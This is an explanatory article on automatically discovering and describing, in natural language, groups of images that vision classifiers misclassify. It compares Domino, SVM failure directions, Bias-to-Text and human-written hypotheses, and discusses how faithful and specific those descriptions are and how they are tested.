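# Describing groups of vision-model errors in natural language: methods, faithfulness and tests

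## What a failure hypothesis claims

An image classifier assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "blond" or "not blond". Developers usually judge it by its overall accuracy, the share of test images it labels correctly, but a classifier with high overall accuracy can still do badly on a particular kind of image. Since about 2022, researchers have built methods that automatically look for these weak spots and describe them in short phrases, such as "blond men" or "stop signs in snow". Each phrase is shorthand for a failure hypothesis, a statement of the form "the model errs more often on images that show X".

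*Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a hair-colour classifier for CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The classifier is right on 86% of blond faces, but on only 38% of the blond faces associated with the keyword "man".

### From a pile of errors to a phrase

Finding such a phrase starts with a validation set, which contains labelled images that the classifier was not trained on. CelebA's validation set has 19,867 portraits. Comparing each portrait's correct label with the classifier's prediction gives the full list of mistakes.

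A method then decides which mistakes belong together. It may treat all the misclassified blond faces as one group, as Kim and colleagues do, or split them into several. Such a group is an error cluster until someone says what its members share. A slice is the subset of the data with a given attribute, such as all the blond men, including those classified correctly. An error slice is a slice on which the classifier does clearly worse than it does overall. Moving from a cluster to a slice introduces the hypothesis, because accuracy on an error cluster is zero by construction, while accuracy on all blond men has to be measured.

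Describing the cluster requires comparing it with a contrast set, usually images of the same class that the classifier got right. Without one, a natural description of misclassified blond faces would be "face" or "hair". In the CelebA case, both words were among the candidates but scored close to zero, because they fit the correctly classified images about as well as the errors.

Some methods work on text. A captioning model writes a one-sentence caption for each image the vision model got wrong, and a program looks for words that recur across the captions. The resulting phrase cannot describe anything the captions leave out.

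Many methods also use CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one vector space. The CLIP similarity of an image and a phrase is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and it measures how well the two match. No natural threshold marks where a phrase becomes true of an image, so methods compare similarities across groups, for example the average over the errors against the average over the contrast set. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) also compares two groups, but without averages. It is the probability that a randomly drawn error scores higher than a randomly drawn success, with 0.5 for chance and 1.0 for perfect separation.

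People suspect that many of the phrases describe errors caused by a spurious correlation, where the model has learned to rely on an irrelevant feature that is linked to a class in the training data. For example, if most blond faces in the training data belong to women, a classifier can do well in training by using female facial features to predict blond hair, but it will then fail on blond men.

The last step is to test the model on other images that fit the phrase. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the full process with an object detector for a self-driving car. A program finds groups of dash-cam photographs on which the detector makes many errors, and a person looks at a group and writes down what it seems to show. The person then checks that description by measuring the detector's accuracy on a new sample of matching photographs.

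Johnson and colleagues argue that the groups a program finds need descriptions because nobody can act on a set of photographs alone. If a company learns that "the model fails to identify stop signs in snow", it can gather more footage in snowy regions or delay the launch there. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023), in *PRIME*, add that a description can go straight into an image generator to produce fresh examples of the hard case. Unlike a list of file names, a description also applies to images outside the group, so anyone can test it. A reader could find fifty stop signs in snow and discover that the detector handles them well. A wrong description wastes money and diverts effort from other problems, and Johnson and colleagues note that the attempted repair may even worsen performance on other groups.

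### Two orders of work

The steps can come in either order, which *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) calls "slice-then-tag" and "tag-then-slice". A slice-then-tag method groups the errors and then looks for a name for each group. *Domino* (2022), the standard early example, clusters images in CLIP's vector space, taking the classifier's mistakes into account, and retrieves text that lies close to each cluster. A tag-then-slice method first describes every image, whether or not the model classified it correctly, using attributes (hair colour, background) and tags (blond, forest). It then checks the tags and their combinations and reports those with low accuracy.

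Rezaei and colleagues argue for tagging images before grouping them. Grouping relies on distances between vectors, and they doubt that images with nearby vectors share features a person would name. They checked this on CelebA, a set of portraits annotated for 40 attributes. If distance were unrelated to shared attributes, a pair of portraits with several attributes in common would be further apart than a random pair half of the time. The figure was still 34% for pairs sharing at least five attributes, and 25% for pairs sharing at least seven. Distance therefore carries some information about shared attributes, but a cluster built on it will still include images that do not belong, so any phrase describing the cluster will fit some of its images poorly.

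With their tag-first method, they found that an animal classifier's accuracy fell from 82% on foxes overall to 48% on foxes standing in dry grass. The tags define the group, so the description must match it, assuming that the tagger labeled the images correctly.

Tagging first, though, can only find failures that its tags can express, so it misses any pattern the tagger has no word for, however many errors that pattern accounts for. Rezaei and colleagues also discard tags that occur on fewer than 50 to 200 images, depending on the dataset, which removes rare conditions before accuracy on them is measured. The number of tag combinations also grows quickly, and much of Chen and colleagues' system is devoted to this problem. Grouping first at least detects a cluster of errors, even when it describes the cluster badly. *GH-ESD* (2025), which deals with object detection, does not fit either order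 neatly. It draws up candidate failure patterns from a language model's general knowledge and descriptions of image regions, and only then verifies them on the data.

### Two questions that sound alike

"What distinguishes the errors?" and "where does the model fail?" are different questions, as an invented example shows. A classifier labels 1,000 images of one class and gets 140 wrong. Two attributes, A and B, are candidates for the phrase describing the errors.

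| | Attribute A | Attribute B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that show it (of 140) | 84 (60%) | 7 (5%) |
| Successes that show it (of 860) | 172 (20%) | 2 (0.2%) |
| Difference in frequency | 40 points | 4.8 points |
| Error rate among images that show it | 33% (84 of 256) | 78% (7 of 9) |
| Error rate among images that lack it | 7.5% (56 of 744) | 13% (133 of 991) |

A describes what distinguishes the errors much better than B does, since most errors have A and most successes do not. But B is much better at describing where the model fails, because the model gets more than half of the images with B wrong, while it still gets two-thirds of the images with A right.

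Both answers use the attribute's frequency among errors and its frequency among successes. The difference between these frequencies measures how well the attribute distinguishes the errors, while the error rate among images with the attribute depends on the ratio of the first frequency to the second. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an image with the attribute is an error equal the overall odds of error (140 to 860) multiplied by this ratio, which is 3 for A and about 21 for B. A rare attribute can therefore have a large ratio even when the difference is very small.

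Much of the literature scores descriptions by subtraction. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) looks for descriptions that are more often true of one set of images than of another, and scores each candidate by its average fit to the first set minus its average fit to the second. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines the validity of a discovery in the same way for collections of text. AUROC has the same issue. For an attribute that an image either has or lacks, it equals one half plus half the difference in frequency, so A gets 0.70 and B gets 0.52, barely above chance. Dunlap and colleagues prefer the broad answer on purpose. In their opening example, "birthday party" is a valid difference between two sets, but "people posing for a picture" separates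 them better.

The CelebA case contains a real pair of this kind. Kim and colleagues' measure, which subtracts average CLIP similarities, gives "man" a score of 1.22 and "player" only 0.42, but accuracy is lower for "player" (28%) than for "man" (38%). Someone who reads the ranking as a list of the worst-served groups would therefore put these two in the wrong order.

The more useful answer depends on the purpose. If images with A failed only as often as images without it, about 65 of the 140 errors would disappear and accuracy would rise from 86% to over 92%. Fixing every error on images with B would remove seven. But the classifier is close to useless for a user whose photographs all show B, and average accuracy doesn't show this.

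Even the claim that "the model fails more often on these images" needs a threshold and a baseline. Johnson and colleagues call a hypothesis correct when accuracy on the group is lower than accuracy on the whole class by more than a set amount, which is 20 points in their main analysis. By that rule, B passes easily and A just fails, with a gap of 19 points. *LADDER* (2024) also compares a subset with its whole class. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) compares images that have an attribute with images that lack it. A's gap is then 25 points, so it would pass the same 20-point threshold. The choice of baseline matters much more for a common attribute than for a rare one, because a common attribute lowers the class average against which it is measured.

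The size of the group also matters. B rests on nine images, and Chen and colleagues' system discards any slice with fewer than ten. In one run, Rezaei and colleagues required at least 30 images and a drop of at least 30 points. Those settings would exclude both A, which is too mild, and B, which is too small. A statistical test is needed to judge whether B's seven errors in nine images could be luck.

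The X in "images that show X" can also be an absence. *LADDER* gives an example from chest X-rays, where a classifier for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) can do worse on patients without a chest tube, the device that treats the condition. Captions tend to mention what is in a picture, so a method that relies on them could easily miss this kind of failure.

### Faithfulness and specificity

A failure hypothesis is faithful if its description is true of the images in the group and the classifier fails more often on images that fit it. "Blond men" is unfaithful if half of the images in the group show women. "Blond people facing the camera" may be true of every image in the group and still be unfaithful, if the classifier does no worse on blond people who face the camera than on others.

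A hypothesis is specific if its description is as wide as the real failure pattern. A description that is too wide includes many images the model gets right, and one that is too narrow covers only part of the pattern. Rezaei and colleagues test a classifier that is right on 86% of ape images overall. On unseen images, its accuracy is 73% when the tag "black" applies, 55% when "black" and "branch" both apply, and 41% when "hang" applies too. "Black apes" is therefore faithful but too wide. To avoid descriptions that are too narrow, Rezaei and colleagues keep a tag only if dropping it would make the group clearly easier, by 10 points for a pair of tags and 5 for a set of three. Under this rule, "black apes hanging from a branch on a sunny day" would lose "on a sunny day" unless sunshine clearly lowered accuracy.

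The same paper uses "specificity" for a different quantity, the AUROC with which a description's CLIP similarity separates images in the group from other images of the same class. This measures how well the description fits the group, but it cannot show whether the group is only part of a larger failure.

A closer model for both definitions comes from outside computer vision. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested short descriptions of what makes single neurons in a language model respond. They treated each description as a claim that the neuron responds to every text that fits the description and to no others. Precision is then the share of fitting texts to which the neuron responds, and recall is the share of texts triggering a response that fit the description. The descriptions had all scored highly under the automatic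 method that wrote them, but in these tests their precision averaged 0.64 and their recall 0.50.

For image errors, precision is the error rate among images that fit the phrase, and recall is the share of all errors that fit it. Attribute A has a precision of 33% and a recall of 60%, while B has 78% and 5%. The analogy is imperfect because a classifier may have several unrelated weaknesses, so an accurate phrase need not cover all the errors. Even within a real weakness, the classifier gets some images right.

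Huang and colleagues also explain how a bad description can get a good score. Suppose a unit responds only to "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The automatic score used ten text samples, the five that activate the unit most and five chosen at random. Because "2001" is rare in ordinary text, it will seldom appear in these samples, so the mistake goes unnoticed. The remedy is to draw test cases from everything the description covers. For "blond men", that means collecting images of blond men in general, not only the misclassified faces that suggested the phrase.

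### True, predictive, causal

A reader can take a phrase like "blond men" as any of three increasingly strong claims: the phrase describes the misclassified images, it predicts errors on other images, or the attributes it names cause the errors.

Whether a description fits the images in its group is the easiest claim to check, but a good fit is weak evidence that the description will predict errors on other images. Johnson and colleagues showed participants groups of 20 images from two automatic methods, asked them to describe each group, and then measured the model's accuracy on other images that matched the description. Predictions from descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of those groups. Johnson and colleagues plausibly suggest that the methods, which look for images with errors, can return an unrepresentative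 sample of an ordinary kind of image. For example, if a detector misses one stop sign in seven with or without snow, a method can still collect the missed signs in snow into a group.

A description can predict errors without identifying their cause. For example, the blond men in CelebA may tend to have shorter hair than the blond women, and short hair may be misleading the classifier. "Blond men" would then predict errors very well, but the cause would be hair length. Zhong and colleagues say that their own system finds correlation rather than causation, and the same is true of any method that only compares how often a description fits two sets.

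Supporting the causal claim requires changing the named thing, holding the rest fixed and checking whether the output changes. Huang and colleagues did this with their language-model units by replacing a unit's value with the one it takes on a different text, and found no evidence that the units have the causal role their descriptions suggest. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) does something similar for images with a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first estimates a list of named concepts and then predicts the class from those estimates alone. Setting one concept to "present" or "absent" and recomputing the prediction shows how much the prediction depends on that concept.

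Konforti and colleagues object that most earlier methods get their descriptions from outside models that have no connection to how the classifier makes decisions, so the explanations may be inaccurate or misleading. This objection seems right when a description is meant to explain what causes the errors. It is weaker when the description is only meant to predict them, because a phrase from any source, even a guess, can be checked by counting errors on new images. Their own approach also requires a classifier built around labelled concepts, and most classifiers are not built this way.

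The difference between predicting errors and identifying their cause matters more for some uses than for others. A company that keeps its detector out of snowy regions needs only the prediction, whether the snow itself or the flat winter light causes the errors. But the prediction holds only while the described feature and the actual cause occur together. If short hair causes a classifier's errors, a warning about blond men will wrongly flag those with long hair and miss blond women with short hair.

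## Domino and failure directions: choosing a phrase from a fixed list, and what people wrote instead

The first methods that named error clusters automatically chose each name from a long list of ready-made phrases. They converted every phrase to a CLIP vector and returned the phrase that best matched the errors. *Domino* introduced this approach in March 2022. Three months later, *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) proposed a different way to measure the match.

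### Subtracting the class average

Domino forms groups of images before naming them. It converts every validation image to a CLIP vector and fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of overlapping groups and estimates how strongly each image belongs to each group. Unlike an ordinary mixture model, which uses only the vectors, Domino's also uses each image's correct label and the classifier's prediction, so the images in a group tend to share a type of mistake as well as an appearance. Raising γ, the weight given to the labels and predictions, favours groups full of errors over groups whose images look alike. Domino fits 25 groups and keeps those whose predictions differ most from the labels.

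To name a group, Domino computes two averages. One is g, the average vector of the group's images, with each image weighted by how strongly it belongs. The other is k, the average vector of all images in the group's most common class. A phrase t with CLIP vector v(t) then gets the score

score(t) = v(t) · (g − k)

where the dot means multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. The phrase with the highest score becomes the description.

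An invented example shows how the subtraction works. Suppose CLIP vectors had only three coordinates, standing for "face", "man" and "hat". A cluster of misclassified blond faces averages (0.9, 0.5, 0.1), while blond faces as a whole average (0.9, 0.1, 0.1). With the cluster average alone, "face" would score higher than "man", 0.9 to 0.5. Subtracting the class average leaves (0, 0.4, 0), so "man" scores higher, 0.4 to 0. Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of coordinates without such clear meanings, but the arithmetic is the same.

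Domino therefore compares the cluster with its whole class, including the errors themselves. Comparing it with only the rest of the class would leave the ranking unchanged. If the cluster averages g and makes up a share p of its class, and the other images average r, then the class average is k = p·g + (1 − p)·r, so g − k = (1 − p)(g − r). Using g − r instead would multiply every score by the same factor, 1/(1 − p).

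*Domino*'s list of phrases depends on the dataset. For ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, it puts "a photo of" in front of each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia. For the CelebA portraits, it starts from thirty templates, such as "a photo of a [blank] woman". A language model called BERT fills in the blanks to make 100,000 phrases, and *Domino* keeps the 10,000 that BERT rates as most plausible. For chest X-rays, the list contains 159,830 pieces of text from physicians' reports.

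The score doesn't measure how often the classifier fails on images that fit the phrase. The classifier's mistakes affect how the images are clustered, but Domino then chooses a phrase only by comparing vectors. Some phrase will always score highest, even if every phrase on the list fits badly.

### Drawing a boundary between right and wrong

Jain and colleagues skip the clusters. For each class, they take the validation images and train a second, very simple classifier to predict whether the original classifier got each one right. This second classifier is a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates two sets of points with a flat boundary. It finds the vector w and the number b that minimise

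½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b))

Here xᵢ is the CLIP vector of image i, and yᵢ is +1 if the original classifier was right about the image and −1 if it was wrong. The first term favours a wide gap between the two sets. The second penalises images that fall on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and C sets the balance between the terms. In training, the errors together count as much as the successes. Otherwise, for a class that the classifier usually gets right, the SVM could do well by predicting "right" every time.

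The vector w is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the successes, so −w points towards the errors. The decision value of any vector x is h(x) = w · x + b. The more negative this value, the harder the SVM predicts the image to be.

Captions have CLIP vectors too, so the SVM can also score text. Jain and colleagues begin with a reference caption that fits the whole class, such as "a photo of a person", with vector r. For a more detailed caption with vector c, they compute

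d(c) = (c − r) / ‖c − r‖

The vector d(c) is the direction in which the added words move the caption, scaled to length one. The caption with the most negative h(d(c)) becomes the description of the errors, and the one with the most positive value describes the easy images. Since b is the same for every caption, the ranking depends only on the angle between d(c) and w.

Both methods remove what the whole class has in common. Domino subtracts an average of images, while Jain and colleagues subtract a caption. They argue that their method is more direct, because Domino describes the middle of a cluster and uses that as a proxy for the pattern of errors.

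The SVM also helps check whether the errors in a class share a pattern, which Domino's naming step does not do. If the errors have nothing in common that CLIP can represent, the SVM will predict them no better than chance on held-out images. Jain and colleagues tested this on CelebA by training a classifier of old and young faces on data in which age and gender were correlated to varying degrees. The stronger the correlation, the better the SVM predicted the classifier's mistakes. A developer can use the SVM's score on held-out images to decide which classes have an error pattern worth captioning.

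But each class gets only one direction. If a classifier misses both blond men and blond people in hats, a single boundary has to cover both groups, and the best caption may describe only the larger group or describe neither well. Jain and colleagues leave separating multiple failures within a class to future work.

### Recovering a name that the researchers already know

Testing whether a method picks the right phrase requires knowing the right answer. Both papers therefore alter the training data so that the classifier will do badly on a chosen group of images, and then check whether the method names that group.

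*Domino* tests its method on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a trained classifier and a planted weakness. These cover natural images, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, but the paper scores the names only for natural images, which come from ImageNet and CelebA. The test includes a trained classifier only if its accuracy is at least 10 points lower on the planted group than elsewhere. Domino then ranks all the phrases on its list, and the result counts as a hit if the group's name, or a synonym from the WordNet dictionary, comes first or among the first ten.

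| Planted weakness | How the training data produce it | Right name first | Right name in first ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare subclass | The subclass makes up 1–10% of its class | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Spurious correlation | The label correlates with another attribute, at a strength of 0.2 to 0.8 | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Mislabelled subclass | 1–30% of the subclass has wrong labels | 39.0% | 48.7% |

A random choice from thousands of phrases would almost never be right, so the subtraction clearly works better than chance. Some of the misses probably come from the earlier clustering step, because Domino cannot name a group that its clustering failed to find. The abstract's 36% figure is for finding the planted group, not naming it, across all three kinds of data.

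The scoring is strict because a close answer, such as "racing" for a group of sports cars, would count as wrong. But the test is easy in another respect, because the planted groups are categories and attributes that the datasets already label, and most have short, ordinary names. A real weakness may need a whole phrase, like "a fish in someone's hands". The test also doesn't show whether a wrong name would have misled anyone, because it doesn't measure accuracy on the images that the chosen phrase describes.

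Jain and colleagues report a higher success rate on an easier task. They used CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 20 broad classes, each with five subclasses. In every broad class, they removed most of the training images of one subclass, such as the beavers among the aquatic mammals. The list for each broad class held only five captions, one for each subclass. The caption for the subclass with images removed ranked first in 80% of the broad classes and in the top two in 95%, compared with 20% and 40% for guessing.

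Their CelebA test used a longer list of 297 captions, which combined three adjectives, three nouns (two of them "man" and "woman") and 33 endings such as "who has a mustache". The training data contained four times as many old men as old women, and four times as many young women as young men. The classifier correctly classified 54% of old women and 57% of young men, compared with about 90% of the other two groups. Old women and young men made up a third of the data but 89% of the images that the SVM flagged as likely errors, and the captions at the extremes of the direction specified the gender.

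Jain and colleagues then looked for weaknesses that nobody had planted. For a classifier of ten kinds of object, their SVM method selected "a photo of a white cat on the grass" as the hard caption for cats. To check such captions, they took the test images whose CLIP vectors lay closest to each one. Averaged over the classes, accuracy on these images was lower than on the images closest to the easy captions. They had not used the test images to choose the captions, but they had used CLIP to choose both the captions and the images. The result therefore shows lower accuracy on images near the hard captions in CLIP space, which is not quite the same as lower accuracy on what the captions describe, such as white cats on grass. Jain and colleagues did confirm by eye that the retrieved images matched the captions.

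### What the list leaves out, and what it lets in

Neither method can produce a description that isn't on its list. If the age classifier had failed on faces lit from one side, the SVM might well have found that direction, but the description would still have come from the same 297 captions about hair, noses and neckties.

Jain and colleagues identified a pattern in chest X-rays by looking at the images and checking the records, without using a caption. They had trained a classifier to detect effusion (fluid around the lungs). Among patients without the condition, the images that the SVM ranked as hardest looked darker and blurrier. The direction of the X-ray beam may explain this, since about 60% of the flagged images were taken from front to back, compared with 38% of all images in the class. The usual view, from back to front, is clearer but requires a patient well enough to stand. A caption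 list could have named the pattern only if its writer had already thought of the beam's direction.

Making the list longer and more varied is the obvious remedy, but it can lead Domino to choose nonsensical phrases. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) ran Domino on two ImageNet classifiers and six classes, including bananas, brooms and lemons. They asked for five clusters per class and generated up to 250,000 candidate phrases for each cluster. The chosen phrases included "a photo of setup by banana" and "a photo of skiing at sandal". In total, 61.6% of the chosen phrases were meaningless or did not refer to the class in question.

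CLIP assigns a vector to any string of words, even a meaningless one. A longer list is therefore more likely to include a meaningless phrase whose vector happens to point in the right direction, and a method that always returns the top match cannot reject it. Jain and colleagues warn that CLIP's vectors for nonsensical captions may be meaningless and that their SVM was trained on images of only one class, so they kept their lists short and relevant.

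Gao and colleagues also tried generating phrases with a captioning model, OFA. It described every image in a cluster, and they kept the caption closest to the cluster's average. The share of unusable phrases fell to 33.3%. Some of these were good English, such as "three oranges and an apple on a white background" for a cluster of lemons, which counted as a failure because it doesn't mention a lemon. That rule may be a little strict, since a description that omits the class can still be informative about the errors.

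A phrase can make sense without predicting errors. To test the remaining phrases, Gao and colleagues used each one to retrieve new photographs from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images from the web. They discarded photographs that did not fit the phrase and counted the classifier's errors on the first 50 that did. The stronger classifier, ViT-H/14, failed on 8.6% of the images for the BERT phrases and 7.3% for the OFA captions. For the older ResNet-50, the rates were 20.4% and 25.5%. The caption "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom" describes a clear scene, but ViT-H/14 classified 90% of the matching photographs correctly.

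Gao and colleagues describe these rates as close to the baselines, and they are similar to the classifiers' error rates on ImageNet itself, 11.5% and 23.7%. But ImageNet accepts only one label per image, while the new test accepted any object that was really there. A fairer comparison is with photographs retrieved by the class name alone ("a photo of a banana"), on which the two classifiers failed 1.3% and 15.7% of the time. Images retrieved with Domino's usable phrases had failure rates roughly 5 to 10 points higher than that on average. This is a small increase, and the calculation excludes the many phrases that Gao and colleagues had already thrown away.

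The conditions were also difficult for Domino here. Gao and colleagues, who were comparing it with their own system, changed Domino's templates so that every BERT phrase contained the class name. They also raised γ from 10 to 40 because the original setting produced clusters without any errors. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, so ViT-H/14 made about six errors in each class, which Domino had to divide into five clusters. Few clusters that small could have a meaningful name. The problem is likely to get worse as classifiers improve and leave fewer errors to group.

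### What people wrote about the same kind of clusters

If the phrase list is the weak point, people looking at the images might describe them better. Johnson and colleagues tested this in a controlled study where participants saw Domino's clusters but not the phrases Domino would have chosen. The study therefore tests the clusters together with human descriptions.

The 15 participants were computer science students with some machine learning experience. They examined a model that detects objects in COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, and an error meant that the model had missed an object. For each of five kinds of object (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), Johnson and colleagues produced four groups of images with each of three methods, making 60 groups in total. The methods were Domino; PlaneSpot, which groups images by the tested model's own internal representation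 instead of CLIP's; and a baseline that drew misclassified images at random.

Each participant first saw 40 random images of a class to get a sense of its variety. They then saw the groups one at a time, each as a grid of 20 images with red borders around the errors, without knowing which method had produced the group. For each group, they wrote a hypothesis describing where the model does badly, marked the images that matched it and rated how hard the group was to describe. Each participant worked on 12 groups, and three people saw each group. The study collected 180 hypotheses in total.

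Johnson and colleagues then tested the hypotheses on other photographs. For each hypothesis, they used CLIP to find the 80 images closest to the description, picked out by hand up to 40 that matched, and measured the model's accuracy on them. A hypothesis counted as correct if this accuracy was more than 20 percentage points below the accuracy on 100 typical images of the class, also retrieved with CLIP. They dropped any hypothesis with fewer than 15 matching images, which left 136 hypotheses and excluded rare conditions from the results.

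Overall, 51% of these hypotheses were correct. The figure was 73% for Domino's clusters, 49% for PlaneSpot's and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant, and it remained so for every threshold between 10 and 40 points. The significance test treats the hypotheses as independent, but three people described each group and each person described twelve groups, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than reported.

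The percentages also depend heavily on how the test images are found. Johnson and colleagues repeated the analysis in two other ways. One compared the matching images with the whole class instead of 100 typical examples. The other also changed the search to favour images that fit the description better than they fit the class name alone.

| Images shown to participants | Correct, main analysis | Correct, compared with whole class | Correct, whole class and changed search |
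|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot clusters | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino clusters | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| All | 51% | 37% | 68% |

The order of the three methods never changes, but the share of Domino's hypotheses that are correct ranges from about half to almost nine in ten, depending on how they are tested. The share varies because CLIP tends to rank clear, unobstructed views of an object highest, and these are easy for the detector. The detector found 88% of the broccoli in the 100 images closest to "a photo of broccoli", but only 58% of the broccoli in the class as a whole. Checking by hand that every image fits the description doesn't solve this. In a trial with five descriptions, the detector was right on 47% of the matching images from the ordinary search and 30% of the matching images from the changed search. So "73% correct" applies to one way of testing,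 and the comparison between methods is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

The 35% for random errors is surprisingly high. It may mean that people can spot a real weakness from a random set of errors. It may also mean that many ordinary descriptions would pass, because detectors do badly on many things, such as small or half-hidden objects. No participants wrote hypotheses without seeing any errors, so the results don't distinguish between these explanations.

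### Why people went wrong

About a quarter of the hypotheses about Domino's clusters were wrong, as were about half of those about PlaneSpot's clusters. Several of the study's findings suggest likely causes, though it was not designed to isolate them.

Clusters that were easy to describe seem to have misled people. Participants found Domino and PlaneSpot clusters easier to describe than random groups of errors, and their descriptions fitted more of the 20 images, with an average of 12.9 for Domino, 12.8 for PlaneSpot and 8.8 for the random groups. But Johnson and colleagues found that a closer fit did not make a hypothesis more likely to be correct, perhaps because the algorithms can group failures from a kind of image on which the model performs normally.

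People also described the same images differently. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the 40 clusters from Domino and PlaneSpot, including one that showed broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the clusters, all three descriptions differed. The true disagreement may be greater, because two descriptions counted as equivalent if either of two judges thought they were. Different descriptions of a cluster can all be correct, but a developer who asks only one colleague won't hear the others.

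The task may have added to the difficulty. Participants had to give one description per cluster, because the developers of these algorithms assume that each cluster represents a single weakness. In an early trial without this rule, people often combined two groups in one answer, for example giraffes in silhouette or giraffes next to a striped animal. Under the rule, participants had to pick one group and ignore the other.

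The participants also had no chance to test their ideas. Several told Johnson and colleagues that they wanted to see how the model did on images beyond the 20 in the grid, and one wanted to retrieve others to see "how good my label (hypothesis) was". Someone who suspects that the detector misses giraffes near zebras could quickly check this by looking at thirty more images of giraffes near zebras.

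The 73% isn't fairly comparable with the mostly unusable phrases that Gao and colleagues got from Domino, so the two results don't show that the clusters were fine and only the naming was bad. Domino had far more errors to cluster from the COCO detector than from ViT-H/14, and the two studies used different classes and tests. Neither study compared Domino's phrases with human descriptions of the same clusters.

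### After the fixed list

With AdaVision, the system that Gao and colleagues compared with Domino, a user types a description, and the program retrieves matching photographs from LAION-5B and runs the classifier on them. Johnson and colleagues' participants had asked for a way to do this. The user marks which predictions are wrong, and the next search looks for images that resemble the failures. When a topic is exhausted, a language model suggests new ones. On new images that fitted the users' descriptions, ViT-H/14 failed 28.5% of the time and ResNet-50 56.9%, although the users had tested only ViT-H/14. These rates are two to four times those for Domino's phrases. AdaVision requires human labour, about 20 minutes per class in this comparison, and one of the researchers did the searching for two of the six classes.

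Automatic methods have mostly stopped relying on a list prepared in advance. Kim and colleagues, who also compare their results with Domino's, take keywords from captions of the misclassified images. Dunlap and colleagues have a language model propose differences between two sets of images based on their captions, and Chen and colleagues tag every image before looking for groups. Candidate phrases in these systems start from a model's captions or tags for the data, so "setup by banana" is unlikely to come up. The candidates can still miss the real pattern if the captions or tags leave it out.

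Domino's scoring calculation has stayed in use longer than its fixed list of phrases. For vectors of length one, the average of several similarities equals the dot product with the average vector. Kim and colleagues' keyword score, the difference between two average CLIP similarities, is therefore the same calculation as v(t) · (g − k), except that g averages all the errors of a class instead of a cluster, and k averages the successes instead of the whole class.

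## Bias-to-Text: keywords from the captions of misclassified images

Bias-to-Text, a method by Kim and colleagues, extracts candidate keywords from the captions of images that a classifier gets wrong. It then uses CLIP to check which keywords fit those images better than the ones the classifier gets right.

### From captions to a score

Bias-to-Text works on one class at a time. For the hair-colour classifier, it takes the blond faces in CelebA's validation set and separates those the classifier labelled "not blond" from those it got right. ClipCap, a captioning model, writes a one-sentence caption for each image.

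A program called YAKE then extracts up to 20 keywords, each at most three words long, from the captions of the misclassified images. YAKE is designed for single documents and rates words by features such as how often and where they occur. Bias-to-Text in effect treats all these captions as one document. It has not yet used the correctly classified images, which is why "face" can be among the candidates.

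The last step scores each keyword against both groups. If W is the set of wrongly classified images, R the set of rightly classified ones, and sim(a, x) the CLIP similarity between keyword a and image x, then

score(a) = (1/|W|) Σ sim(a, x) over W − (1/|R|) Σ sim(a, x) over R

A positive score means that the keyword is, on average, more similar to the misclassified images than to the correctly classified ones, and a negative score means the opposite. Suppose the word "man" has similarities of 0.25, 0.24 and 0.23 with three misclassified faces, and 0.23, 0.22 and 0.21 with three correctly classified ones. The averages are 0.24 and 0.22, so the score is 0.02.

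Kim and colleagues report much larger scores, such as 1.22 for "man" and 7.01 for "swings". A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the difference between two average cosines can't exceed 2. The paper states no multiplier, but the software that OpenAI released with CLIP multiplies cosines by 100 before turning them into probabilities, and the same factor here would explain the scores. If so, the 1.22 for "man" is a gap of about 0.012 between two average cosines.

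A developer can't translate a keyword's score into a number of errors or a drop in accuracy. Two keywords with the same score may separate the groups to different degrees, because the score ignores how much a word's similarity varies from image to image. Small differences in score deserve little weight, because the paper gives "man" a score of 1.22 in its full table of CelebA keywords but 1.06 in two other tables.

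### What the scores get right about blond faces

The CelebA table gives each keyword's score and the classifier's accuracy on the blond faces whose captions contain that keyword. Accuracy on all blond faces is 86.0%.

| Keyword | Score | Accuracy | Difference from all blond faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1.22 | 38.2% | −47.8 points |
| player | 0.42 | 27.8% | −58.2 points |
| actress | −1.28 | 83.3% | −2.7 points |

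The scores separate the two keywords that mark serious weaknesses from the harmless one. "Man" and "player" have positive scores and very low accuracy, while "actress" has a clearly negative score and near-average accuracy. Checking every keyword with a positive score would reveal that the classifier fails on blond men.

Rarity may explain why "player" still scores lower than "man" despite its lower accuracy, since a difference between averages favours common attributes.

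The captioner's choice of words also affects which images a keyword covers. A caption usually has one noun for the person, so a man whom ClipCap calls a "player" may not count among the images for "man". The two accuracy figures therefore describe images whose captions use a certain word, and these are not quite the same as groups of people. A portrait seldom shows what someone does for a living, so "player" and "actress" are partly guesses from clothes and background.

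The negative score for "actress" suggests that the matching faces are easier than average, but accuracy on them is slightly below average. The score is calculated from every blond face, while the accuracy covers only those with "actress" in the caption. Keyword selection may also lower the accuracy figure, because YAKE is run only on the captions of misclassified images, so a word that happens to appear in many of them is more likely to be selected.

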